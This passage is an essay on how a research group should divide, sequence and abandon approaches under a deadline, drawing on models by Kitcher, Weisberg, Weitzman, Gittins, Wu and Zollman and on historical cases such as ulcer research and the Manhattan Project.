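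Most scientists chose the harder project when everyone could see everyone else, which was the right division for a community of that size. When they could see no further than 12 units, most chose the easier project, and when they could see less than seven units, nobody worked on the harder one. Each scientist saw only a few people on the easier project and concluded that she should work on it.

Disagreement about how easy the projects were put fewer scientists on the wrong one. When Muldoon and Weisberg gave the scientists beliefs that varied widely but were correct on average, about 7% chose the wrong project. The figure rose to nearly 12% when one project was much easier than the other. When they combined disagreement with very limited sight, the two errors partly cancelled out, because some scientists overestimated the prospects of the harder project and joined it.

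They also question what a 50% ceiling means. They argue that an approach either rests on good assumptions or doesn't, so its real chance is one or zero and any other figure is a bet. Kitcher had anticipated part of this objection, replying that scientists have a rough sense of when a method has too many or too few people, and that his probabilities idealise that sense. This seems reasonable for twelve people who meet every morning and can count who is working on A, but it is much weaker for a worldwide field, where most researchers know only their own part of it. *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) adds that moving scientists between methods is difficult in practice, and that institutions inside and outside science may have to play a major part.

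Other critics doubt that the priority rule should be used to divide effort. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that the rule is poorly described as regulating effort, because of the way news of discoveries spreads through a community. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that the rule discourages scientists from repeating each other's work, so the case for it depends on assuming that published findings can be replicated. This objection matters a good deal when failure would be catastrophic, because a group that stops after one apparent success has nothing to fall back on if the result is wrong.

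### Searching for approaches nobody has listed

The twelve started with a list of six approaches. Often there is no such list, and part of the work is finding out which approaches exist. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models this search as exploration of a grid of 101 by 101 patches, with opposite edges joined. Each patch stands for one narrowly defined approach, which combines a question, instruments, methods and background theory. The height of a patch is the significance of what a scientist would learn there. Most of the grid is flat and has no significance, but two hills rise from it. The scientists start on the flat part and learn the height of a patch only by visiting it or seeing what a neighbour found.

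Weisberg and Muldoon compared three ways of searching. Controls ignore everyone else and try to climb whenever they find a slope. Followers look at the eight patches around them and prefer higher patches that someone has already visited. Mavericks prefer patches that nobody has visited.

In *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg 2010), groups of 200 followers found at least one peak 60% of the time and both peaks only 12% of the time. Mavericks always found both, even in small groups. After 200 rounds, 400 mavericks had visited 90% of the patches with any significance, whereas 400 followers had visited only 17% after 1,000 rounds. Adding a few mavericks to a group of followers also helped the followers, by opening up patches they would otherwise have avoided.

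Real communities don't consist only of mavericks, and Weisberg suspected that cost was the reason. He gave the community a fixed budget and made each maverick's move cost ten times as much as a follower's. Mavericks alone still did best in most cases. A mix of mavericks and followers did better only when the budget was so small that mavericks alone would use it up in about 25 rounds.

Part of this comparison was faulty, so the results support trying everything less strongly than they appear to. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the original code and found errors in two of the three strategies. According to the published description, a control on flat ground should walk in a straight line and occasionally change direction, but in the code it stood still 98% of the time.

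Alexander and colleagues then tried two simple strategies in groups of ten. Scientists who walked in straight lines, ignoring the hills, found both peaks in an average of 1,855 rounds, compared with 6,075 for the original controls. Scientists who wandered at random until they reached a slope, and then climbed it, took an average of 249 rounds. The comparison slightly favors the wanderers, because they could tell which way was up while the controls had to find out by trial and error, but this is unlikely to explain a 24-fold difference. Alexander and colleagues conclude that the original simulations exaggerated the benefits of mixing strategies, and that deliberately seeking novelty is not necessarily the best way to search.

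They also tried more rugged landscapes, whose overall shape the scientists cannot make out. There, learning from others helped only in particular circumstances, which depend on features of the landscape that scientists may have no way of knowing. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, also extended the landscape model and found that learning from others and using a variety of search methods helped only when the problem was difficult enough.

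Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, blames implausible modelling choices for the original result that everyone should be a maverick. Her own landscape has explorers, who look for new approaches, and extractors, who work through the promising areas that explorers find. A community with both does better, as one would expect. In a 2014 preprint of the paper, she explains that the division stops being useful if scientists are too inflexible in choosing new topics and know too little about work unlike their own. The community gains more from it as scientists become more flexible and better informed.

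It is unclear how far this applies to the twelve. Weisberg and Muldoon say their model suits a specialised topic on which scientists pursue slightly different goals and one discovery doesn't end the work, such as how young children understand pretend play. They think Kitcher's suits a race with a definite end, such as the search for the structure of DNA. A group trying to prevent a catastrophe needs one solution, and visiting 90% of the interesting patches has little value in itself. The landscape models are more relevant if the group suspects its list of six is incomplete. It could then ask one of the three people who are not on A to look for a seventh approach, but given Thoma's restriction, this is worth doing only if the others would hear about what that person found and be willing to work on it.

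## Should approaches be tried together or one after another?

So far the twelve researchers have chosen their approaches at the start and stayed with them. They could instead all work on A first and decide whether to start B after seeing how it goes. This saves the effort B would have taken if A succeeds, but loses time if A fails.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Nelson weighed these gains and losses with an invented example, which Scherer sets out in full. The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several designs, but doesn't know which are good. Building a prototype of any design costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that tests show the design is good, in which case finishing it costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months.

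With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million (10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100) and the expected time is 58 months (20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50).

If the Air Force builds two prototypes at once, both are poor only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million, and the expected time is 20 + 0.64 × 20 + 0.36 × 50 = 50.8. The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because the Air Force is less likely to have to finish a poor design.

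A third prototype cuts the expected time to 46.5 months but raises the expected cost to $90.8 million, so whether to build it depends on how much a month is worth. Nelson assumed that each month of delay costs $1 million. A good design then saves $80 million compared with a poor one, through $50 million less in development costs and 30 fewer months of delay. There is a 14.4% chance that the first two prototypes are poor and the third is good, so the third is worth about $11.5 million. The chance that a fourth is the first good one is 8.6%, which makes it worth only $6.9 million, less than it costs. It is therefore best to build three in parallel.

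The example meets Nelson's conditions for parallel work: a large advance, real uncertainty and cheap prototypes. If the Air Force could already pick out a good design, it would need only one prototype. The second prototype is worth $19.2 million here, so if prototypes cost $20 million each, the Air Force should build only one. A longer summary of Nelson's memorandum adds that early work must substantially reduce the uncertainty.

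Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, explains why this last condition matters. Suppose the only way to learn how a $100 million system will turn out is to spend all of it. A buyer who can afford only one system should choose the one with the best initial estimate, however unreliable the estimates are. Uncertainty becomes a reason to start several projects when a small early payment would show which one to finish.

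Klein also reports that estimates were unreliable in the military projects RAND studied. Of six fighter aircraft, four ended up with different engines from those planned, and only one kept both its planned technology and role. Klein admits that the studies were not a statistical sample. They also covered ambitious projects, so research with more modest aims may be easier to predict.

### Building one at a time

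Nelson compared only plans that build all the prototypes at the same time. Scherer objects that the Air Force could instead build one prototype and start another only if the first turns out to be poor. If it builds up to three this way, and finishes the third design whatever the tests show, it has the same 78.4% chance of finding a good design as it would with three in parallel. On average it pays for only 1.96 prototypes, so the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months.

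| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost plus $1 million per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Up to three, one at a time | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |
| Two at once, then two more if both are poor | 83.7 | 51.1 | 134.8 |

The last plan combines both methods and is the best of the plans at Nelson's price for delay. It is almost as fast as building two at once and costs $4 million less, because the Air Force tries again before settling for a poor design.

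Scherer reached a similar conclusion about the company whose experiments each have a 1% chance of success. It should plan for up to 174 experiments over two years, stopping when one succeeds, instead of running 108 in the first year. This raises its chance of at least one success from 66% to 83% and brings a much higher profit. Adding a third or fourth year raises the profit only slightly.

In another of Scherer's calculations, each project has a 5% chance of success and the aim is a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The schedule that needs the fewest projects on average runs 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17. The biggest batches come last because an early success would make them unnecessary. On average, the group would run about 23 of the 60 projects. Running ten in every period would raise the average only to about 24, so the exact schedule matters much less than being able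 to stop early.

### Which approach should go first?

A group that tries approaches in turn also has to choose an order. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves this problem for independent options. The searcher pays to learn each option's value, can stop at any time, and keeps only the best reward found. Weitzman compares the options to closed boxes and calls his solution Pandora's Rule.

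The rule depends on a number for each option, its reservation value (Weitzman says "reservation price"). Imagine that you already have a guaranteed reward and could pay to open one box, keeping whichever reward is larger. If the guaranteed reward is small, the box is worth opening. If it is large enough, the box isn't. The reservation value, z, is the guaranteed reward at which you wouldn't mind either way. At that point, the cost of opening the box equals the average gain from opening it:

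c = E[max(v − z, 0)]

Here c is the cost, v is the uncertain reward in the box, and E is the average over the possible rewards. The searcher should always open the box with the highest reservation value next, and stop once the best reward found so far is higher than the reservation value of every unopened box.

In Weitzman's example, a company is looking for a cheaper way to make something and will use only one of two new technologies, alpha and omega. Developing alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Developing omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Alpha looks much better on its own, since it is worth 62.5 on average after costs, compared with 28 for omega.

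If we ignore interest, alpha's reservation value z solves 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z), so z is 70. Omega's solves 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z), so z is 140. The company should develop omega first because its reservation value is higher.

Starting with omega is better because the company can skip alpha if omega works. If it starts with alpha, it will want to try omega afterwards even if alpha saves 100, because a 20% chance of gaining another 140 is worth 28 and costs only 20, so it always pays for both. If it starts with omega, it has a 20% chance of saving the 15 that alpha costs, which raises the average gain from 75 to 78. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives the same explanation. Weitzman's own version includes interest and a longer development time for omega, which narrows the difference to 56.3 against 55.9, but starting with omega is still better.

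Omega goes first because its prize is much bigger than alpha's, whereas the twelve researchers' approaches all aim at the same prize. An approach that costs c and has a chance p of winning a prize worth V has a reservation value of V − c/p. The group should therefore start with whichever approach has the highest chance of success relative to its cost. V doesn't affect the order, so higher stakes are no reason to try a long shot earlier.

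An approach that is unlikely to work can still be worth trying first if it is quick. Suppose approach A has a 50% chance of success and takes ten months, while B has a 10% chance and takes one month. Trying A first, and B only if A fails, takes 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 10.5 months on average. Starting with B takes 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 months. If there is time for both, the chance of success is 55% in either order. This assumes that a failed attempt uses up only time and money. If it could do serious harm, safer approaches might have to come first.

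### What does a deadline change?

Now suppose the catastrophe will happen in ten months. If the group starts with B and it fails, only nine months remain, which is too little time for A. Starting with B therefore gives a 10% chance of success, and starting with A gives 50%. If a second team can work on B while the group works on A, the chance is 55%.

Weitzman says that his rule doesn't allow for a binding time limit, which he compares to a limit on how many boxes the searcher can open. If the company has time for only one technology, it should choose alpha. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly the rule can do when each option has its own deadline. In its example, two boxes have almost the same reservation value. Following the rule, the searcher opens the one with the slightly higher value first, and by then the other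 has expired. Depending on the numbers, she can get about a hundredth of what she could have got by opening the other box first, or even less.

No equally simple rule is known to give the best order once time matters. Amanatidis, Fusco and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box Problem Over Time*, study a general version in which costs and rewards change over time. They find that working out the best strategy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. For the version with deadlines, Qin and colleagues have a fairly simple method that guarantees at least half of the best possible average result. A group with only a few approaches can compare the possible orders directly.

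Nelson's price of $1 million per month also fits a catastrophe badly. With a fixed deadline, finishing a month early may add no value and finishing a month late may make the work worthless, so what matters is the chance of finishing in time. Suppose each stage in the aircraft example takes exactly as long as expected and the deadline is 40 months away. Three prototypes at once then give a 78% chance of finishing in time and two give 64%, while one prototype, or up to three in sequence, gives only 40%.

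So time pressure favours parallel work, at least for an Air Force that can pay for another team, but the twelve researchers have to split the team they have. If A and B each need 24 researcher-years of work, all twelve can finish A in two years and B in another two, or six can work on each and finish both after four. With a deadline three years away, they would finish one approach by working in sequence and neither by working in parallel. Parallel work helps them only if extra people don't speed up an approach in proportion. If each approach instead depends on a two-year experiment that more people can't shorten, six people on each can finish both in two years.

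### Learning from the first attempt

Trying approaches one after another makes more sense when people can learn from failure. Suppose two approaches each have a 30% chance of success. Trying them together gives a 51% chance that at least one works. If the group tries one first and its failure teaches them enough to raise the other's chance to 40%, the total chance of success is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%. But the group may run out of time for the second attempt, and in this example working in sequence is better only if the chance of having enough time is above 75%. Without any learning, working in sequence cannot give a better chance of success than working in parallel, although it may cost less.

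*Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) models the same trade-off in product design. Testing in parallel is faster but takes more tests, because designers can't use the results of one test to plan the next. The best mix depends on the cost of a test, how long it takes and how much the designers already know. Scherer adds that teams working at the same time can learn from each other, which strengthens the case for parallel work. The twelve would get some of this benefit by talking to each other.

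### Should the favourite come first?

Carnehl and Schneider (2021) argue in *On Risk and Time Pressure* that when a deadline is approaching, starting with the favourite approach and looking for alternatives only if it disappoints can lower the chance of success.

In Carnehl and Schneider's model, one person has an initial idea that may be fundamentally flawed. At any moment she can work on it or look for an alternative. If she finds an alternative, she still has to turn it into a solution, so finding one just before the deadline is useless. If only success matters, not how much effort it takes, she should look for alternatives first. If she finds none, she should spend the remaining time on the initial idea, which Carnehl and Schneider call a "Hail Mary", after a desperate late pass in American football. If the deadline is close from the start, she should work on the initial idea throughout.

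Their illustrations use rates that can be read in years. The initial idea has a 75% chance of being sound, and a sound idea takes 16 months on average to produce a solution. Finding an alternative takes a year on average, and so does turning it into a solution. Suppose that she has two years, and switches to an alternative as soon as she finds one:

| Plan for the two years | Chance of success |
|---|---|
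| Initial idea throughout | 58% |
| Half a year on the initial idea, a year of searching, half a year on the initial idea | 61% |
| A year of searching, then a year on the initial idea | 64% |

The last two plans divide her time between searching and the initial idea in the same way, but in a different order. The order matters because a year's work on the initial idea is just as likely to succeed at the end as at the beginning, while an alternative is worth less the later she finds it. With these rates, she should stop searching about 13 months before the deadline.

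A researcher who wants to limit her effort has a reason to begin with her initial idea, since an early success saves work. She may then start on it, leave it to look for alternatives and come back to it near the end. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* points out that she comes back because of the deadline, not because she has learned anything new about the idea. Carnehl and Schneider use this pattern to explain "false starts", in which entrepreneurs launch a product before finding out what customers want. For a group trying to prevent a catastrophe, saving some effort is a weak reason to accept a lower chance of success.

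In some of Carnehl and Schneider's calculations, an entrepreneur is less likely to succeed overall when her initial idea is more likely to be sound, because she waits longer before looking for alternatives. A shorter deadline can make her start looking sooner, so an investor might deliberately set the deadline earlier than necessary.

The advantage of searching first depends on the initial idea keeping its value while she works on something else, and on work on that idea teaching her nothing useful about the alternatives. In the model, she also gains nothing by dividing her effort, because each additional hour on a task is as productive as the first. The twelve researchers face diminishing returns on A, so they could keep most people on it and have the others start looking for alternatives immediately, while there is still time to develop one.

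## When should a promising approach be given up?

Suppose the twelve researchers have worked on A for a year and have no solution. A may be a dead end, or it may be sound and the problem harder than they thought, in which case the other approaches would be slow too. They need a stopping rule, which sets when to withdraw effort from an approach, and it has to account for the two explanations looking much the same to the people working on A.

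### How much should a year of failure count?

We assume that all twelve work on one approach at a time, which keeps the sums simple. Approach A has a 50% chance of being sound, meaning that enough work would eventually solve the problem. Approaches B to F each have a 10% chance of being sound, independently of A and of each other. Each year of work on a sound approach has a 50% chance of success, and work on an unsound one never succeeds.

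At the start, there is a 25% chance that A is sound and succeeds within the year, a 25% chance that it is sound but fails that year, and a 50% chance that it is unsound. A year without a solution rules out the first possibility. The other two had a combined chance of 75%, so the chance that A is sound is now 25/75, or 33%. This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If p is the initial chance that an approach is sound, the chance after n years of failure is:

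p(½)ⁿ / (p(½)ⁿ + 1 − p)

For A this gives 20% after two years, 11% after three and 6% after four. The chance that one more year on A succeeds is half of each figure, so it falls from 25% at the start to 5.6% after three years and 2.9% after four. B's first year has a 5% chance of success, so the group should switch to B if A hasn't succeeded after four years. The group should treat the years already spent only as evidence against A, not as a reason to stay.

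It also has no reason to give up A permanently. After it spends a year on each of B to F, A is again the best option, because another year on A has a 2.9% chance of success, compared with 2.6% for any of the others.

### The Gittins index

The comparison between A and B is a simple case of a rule named after the mathematician John Gittins. It applies when someone must repeatedly choose among uncertain options, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Each option gets a score, the Gittins index. To find it, consider every possible rule for working on that option for a while and then stopping, and take the highest value of this ratio:

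expected reward before stopping / expected time before stopping

Reward and time count for less the further off they are. If the options are independent and each changes only when someone works on it, the best policy is always to work on the option with the highest index.

The index can differ a lot from the average. Suppose one project is certain to yield 9 a year. Another yields either 10 a year forever or nothing at all, with equal probability, and the first year reveals which. Each year of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. The uncertain project yields only 5 a year on average, but you can leave after one year if it yields nothing. Under that rule, the expected reward is 50 and the expected time is 5.5 years, both discounted. Dividing the reward by the time gives an index of about 9.1, which is higher than the certain project's 9, so it is better to try the uncertain project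 first.

An approach that people can check quickly therefore deserves more of a chance than its average suggests. Weitzman's reservation value is a similar measure for boxes whose contents are fully known once opened, while the Gittins index also covers options that people learn about gradually. Each failure makes any of the twelve approaches look worse, so ranking them by index is the same as ranking them by their chance of success in the next year.

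### What if nobody knows how hard the problem is?

Now suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A year's work on a sound approach still succeeds half the time if the problem is easy, but only 10% of the time if it is hard.

| Years on A without success | Chance A is sound, if the problem is known to be easy | Chance A is sound, if the problem may be hard | Chance the problem is hard |
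|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 41% | 56% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 59% |
| 3 | 11% | 30% | 61% |
| 4 | 6% | 26% | 61% |

Three years of failure are now much weaker evidence against A. They also make B less attractive, because a hard problem would slow work on B too. If the group again compares the chances for the next year, it should stay on A for six years instead of four.

The Gittins index no longer applies, because failure on one approach changes what the group should expect from the others. The economist Nicholas Wu works out what to do instead in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*. In his model, a researcher can devise a new approach at any time, at a fixed cost. Every new approach has the same chance of being sound, and she can't tell which ones are. A sound approach produces a solution sooner, on average, if the problem is easy. She wants to succeed early and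 has limited effort to give at any moment.

A researcher who knows how difficult the problem is should work on her first approach for a fixed amount of time, drop it, devise another, give that the same amount of time, and so on. She should never return to an abandoned approach, because a new one always takes the same effort to devise and has no record of failure. She should spend longer on each approach when new ones take more effort to devise, and less time when sound approaches tend to succeed quickly.

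If she doesn't know the difficulty, she should go back to earlier approaches. She works on the first approach up to some limit, then devises a second and works on it alone until it has had as much effort as the first. She then divides her time equally between the two until both reach a higher limit. Once they do, she devises a third, brings it up to the level of the others, and works on all three together, continuing this way with a higher limit each time.

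In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If we read the model's time units as years, a sound approach takes six months on average to solve an easy problem and a year to solve a hard one. The researcher spends 1.06 years on the first approach, then the same amount of time on the second. She then works on both for about seven weeks before devising a third.

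During her first 1.06 years, the chance that the first approach is sound falls from 75% to 41%. It rises back to 43% while she fails with the second approach, because she now has more reason to blame the problem for her earlier failure. But a harder problem also slows down sound approaches, so her expected rate of success with the first approach still falls by about 0.4%. The rate for a new approach falls by about 7%, and she would have to spend resources devising it, so returning to the first approach for a while is now the better choice.

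So "abandoning" an approach should often mean setting it aside. The group should write down what it tried, keep the materials, and make sure that somebody could start again. The model makes this look easier than it is, because it assumes that returning takes no time or effort and that an old approach stays usable in the meantime. A real research team may have lost the only person who could run the equipment. Seven weeks would hardly be worth it if the team needed three months to restart.

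Wu also finds that if hard problems are slow to solve but not impossible, the researcher should keep devising new approaches for as long as she fails. This holds even if she would never have started had she known that the problem was hard. After enough failure, she concludes that all her existing approaches are probably unsound. She learns nothing about the problem's difficulty from failing with an unsound approach, so her estimate of the difficulty moves back towards its starting value, and a new approach again seems worth devising. If hard problems are impossible, she eventually stops devising new approaches.

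### Can a group give up too soon because everyone talks?

A group can also drop a good approach because its members all react to the same bad luck. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) describes four medical researchers choosing between a well-understood old treatment and a new one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one.

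Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests go slightly against it. Each such result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so the chance of getting two when it is better is 16%. When the four researchers share their results, their estimates of the probability that the new treatment is better fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. They all now prefer the old treatment, and because using it teaches them nothing about the new one, they never find out that they were wrong. If the most confident researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would still have been 56%, and she would have run another test.

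Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each simulated researcher starts with a random belief, repeatedly uses the treatment she prefers, and updates her belief based on her own results and those of the people she is connected to. In a "cycle", the researchers form a ring and each sees only her two neighbours' results, while in a "complete" network everyone sees everyone's results. A run ends when everyone has gone back to the old treatment or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

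Across 10,000 runs for each setting, researchers in the cycle settled on the better treatment more often than those in the complete network, because a string of bad results reached only nearby researchers and others kept testing. But good results also spread more slowly in the cycle. Weisberg notes that groups of ten researchers reached the right answer about five times faster in complete networks.

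The cycle's advantage is quite fragile. For *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%, which are extremely hard to tell apart. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment's rate was 51%, and disappeared at 52.5% and above.

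Larger groups also had less to gain from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better treatment 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle found it 100% of the time but took an average of 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that less communication helps only when the options are very similar, the group is small and each round produces little data, and that otherwise it only slows the group down.

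Twelve people working on a new and difficult problem could easily meet all three conditions, so they can't dismiss the danger. But hiding results from each other seems a bad way to reduce it when they have a deadline. They could instead share everything and ask someone to keep testing the less popular approach. A later model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which researchers sometimes try the option that looks worse, gives this idea some support. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran that model, the cycle did better than the complete network if researchers tried the worse-looking option 5% of the time, but did worse if they tried it 35% of the time. Both differences shrank when the better option was easier to recognise.

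Jingyi Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that anything that keeps scientists working on different theories, including protection for unpopular ideas, can do harm once one theory has proved successful and the community should quickly agree on it.

### The bacteria that came back

The search for a bacterial cause of peptic ulcers is a popular example of an approach that scientists gave up too soon. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed ulcers on stomach acid. In the usual account, research on bacteria stopped because the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported in 1954 that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the stomach lining. His staining method was unsuitable for detecting the bacteria in question. In the 1980s Marshall and Warren showed that a bacterium was the main cause of ulcers, and they later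 won a Nobel Prize. Zollman used the case in a later paper to illustrate how a misleading result can spread through a well-connected community.

Palmer's study probably didn't drive most researchers away from the bacterial hypothesis, because they seem to have left before it came out. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers, published from 1943 to 1953, before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed the idea in any detail. The search didn't cover work in other languages and may have missed some papers.

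Researchers had some reasonable grounds for giving up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others couldn't reproduce their results. Cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion seemed to work as a treatment. Doctors were also increasingly interested in stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. The failures counted against particular bacteria and methods, but they discredited the whole approach. A sound approach can fail because people have tried only bad versions of it.

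Researchers should not assume that an unpopular idea is usually worth sticking with. Edward Rosenow also thought that bacteria caused ulcers, but he believed they spread from infections elsewhere in the body, such as the teeth and tonsils, and he recommended removing the infected parts. Radomski and colleagues report that this line of research faded after critics pointed out that the treatment was impractical and dangerous. Researchers were clearly right to give it up, and few people outside the history of medicine have heard of the episode.

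Suppose scientists abandon 100 approaches, of which five are sound, and three of those five are later revived and succeed. The books will be about those three, so a reader who knows only the books will think that abandoned approaches usually deserve another chance, even though 95 of the 100 don't.

### Do philosophers offer a better test?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists should judge a research programme by how it develops over time. In his account, published in 1970, a programme has a "hard core" of assumptions, which its supporters protect by changing something else when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true. Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet is a standard example of this success. The programme is degenerating if the changes only explain away known results.

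So after a failure, the twelve can ask whether they have revised A in a way that leads to a new prediction or have only found an excuse.

Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos, objected that the test gives no practical advice without a time limit, and that any limit would be arbitrary. A degenerating programme might recover, and if it is reasonable to wait a year for that, it may be just as reasonable to wait two. Whatever the limit, the programme's supporters can always ask for a little longer. Lakatos accepted that scientists could rationally stay with a degenerating programme, as long as they were honest about its record. He also thought journals could refuse to publish their work and foundations could refuse to fund it.

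I think Feyerabend is right that a limit can't be set from a programme's record alone, but the twelve can set one by comparing the programme with other approaches. In the easy version of the example, the limit was four years because a fifth year on A was worth less than a first year on B. Uncertainty about difficulty moved it to six, so the limit depends on estimates that could be badly wrong. That is a reason to treat it as approximate, but not to wait indefinitely, because each extra year on A is a year the group can't spend on B.

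Feyerabend also wanted scientists to develop theories that contradict the established one, even when the established one is doing well. He argued that some of the evidence against a theory comes to light only when somebody works on a rival. His example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. A rival theory, on which heat is the motion of molecules, helped physicists recognise that this jittering conflicted with the strict form of the second law of thermodynamics. If he is right, work on B can be valuable even if B fails, because it may expose a flaw in A. However, Feyerabend also defended holding on to theories that are in trouble, and twelve people can't keep starting new approaches if they never leave an old one.

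Larry Laudan proposed a more practical answer, with separate rules for acceptance and pursuit. Researchers should accept the research tradition that has solved the most important problems overall, but pursue the one that is currently making the fastest progress. Suppose A has solved twenty smaller problems in ten years but only one in the last two, while B has solved five, four of them in the last two years. Under Laudan's rules, the researchers could keep trusting A's results and still move to B. But new approaches often start with the easy problems, so B's early progress may make it look more promising than it is.

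The ulcer case is awkward for both Lakatos and Laudan. In 1950 research on acid was producing treatments and research on bacteria was producing failed replications, so doctors applying either test would probably have left bacteria alone. More recent work on pursuit is instead about whether an approach still has something worth trying. Before the study of the 162 papers, Šešelja and a co-author had argued that the bacterial approach deserved pursuit in the 1950s even after Palmer's results. It had open lines of research, and its supporters could have answered each of the main objections. Two researchers had warned about the staining method before Palmer used it. On this view, most doctors could sensibly have worked on acid while a few repeated Palmer's study with a better stain.

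This test is easier to pass than the others, perhaps too easy, since an inventive researcher can nearly always think of one more experiment. It needs something like Fischer's comparison of expected gains with costs, so that researchers run only the experiments that are likely to be informative enough to justify their cost.

### Writing a stopping rule

A stopping rule should specify a result that a sound approach would probably produce and an unsound one probably wouldn't, along with a date for checking. Suppose a sound version of A has a 90% chance of producing some intermediate result within a year, and an unsound version has a 30% chance. If the result doesn't appear, the chance that A is sound falls from 50% to 12.5%. The group would have learned only slightly more from three years without a full solution.

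The test must be one that a sound approach would pass even if the problem is hard. If a sound version of A had only a 40% chance of passing, failing would lower the chance that A is sound only to 46%. The group should agree on these figures before the results come in, so that nobody is choosing them to explain away a failure.

The rule should also specify where people will go if they leave A. A's failure on a test is a reason to leave only if they would do more good elsewhere, and if B has failed a similar test, the problem itself may be causing both failures. The date for checking A must leave enough time to try B before the deadline.

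Someone who doesn't work on A should help decide whether to give it up. The people on A know it best, but they are also the ones who would have to start again. Wu finds a similar conflict between an investor and an entrepreneur who has to do the work of thinking up new approaches but receives only part of the reward. The entrepreneur works hard but spends too long on each approach.

Finally, the rule should cover how much effort stays on the approach and what would justify a return to it. Suppose nine of the twelve are on A. They might agree that two people from outside A will check for the intermediate result after two years. If it hasn't appeared, seven of the nine will move to other approaches, and two will stay for another six months to record what failed and try any cheap experiments that remain. The group will reopen A if the other approaches run into the same difficulty, or if someone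 finds a fault in the test, as doctors eventually did with Palmer's stain.

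## What do past emergency programmes show?

Governments working to deadlines have faced choices like the one in the invented example of the twelve researchers. In 1942 the United States paid for several ways of making material for an atomic bomb at the same time, and in 2020 it did much the same for Covid-19 vaccines. In 1962 NASA compared several ways of landing on the Moon and developed only one.

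### Which horse is slower?

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split and release neutrons that split more atoms. In 1942 physicists knew of two candidates, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up 0.72% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest because its atoms are only about 1% lighter. Plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor, and nobody had yet built a working one.

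There were three leading ways of separating uranium. Gaseous diffusion pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter atoms cross slightly faster. Electromagnetic separation sends a beam of uranium past a magnet, which deflects the lighter atoms more. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier atoms collect at the outer edge. Plutonium could come from a reactor that used either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons. Scherer therefore counts five approaches, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million. Hershberg, in *Conant & the Bomb*, counts four, because he treats the two plutonium routes as one.

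The chemist James Conant oversaw this work for Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office. In a letter to Bush that spring, Conant argued against discarding any of the five. He wrote that all looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays could make one take six months or a year longer than another. Anyone who dropped two or three might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (quoted in Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

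Conant thought several approaches would probably work, and he wanted whichever would be ready first. To estimate how much time parallel work saves, suppose each approach is delayed by between zero and twelve months, with every length of delay equally likely and each delay independent of the others. On average, a single approach is then six months late, the fastest of two is four months late, and the fastest of five is two months late. The second approach saves two months for its $100 million, but the fifth saves only about 12 days. RAND's economists reached a similar conclusion, which Lenfle summarises as a rapid fall in the value of extra parallel projects beyond three or four.

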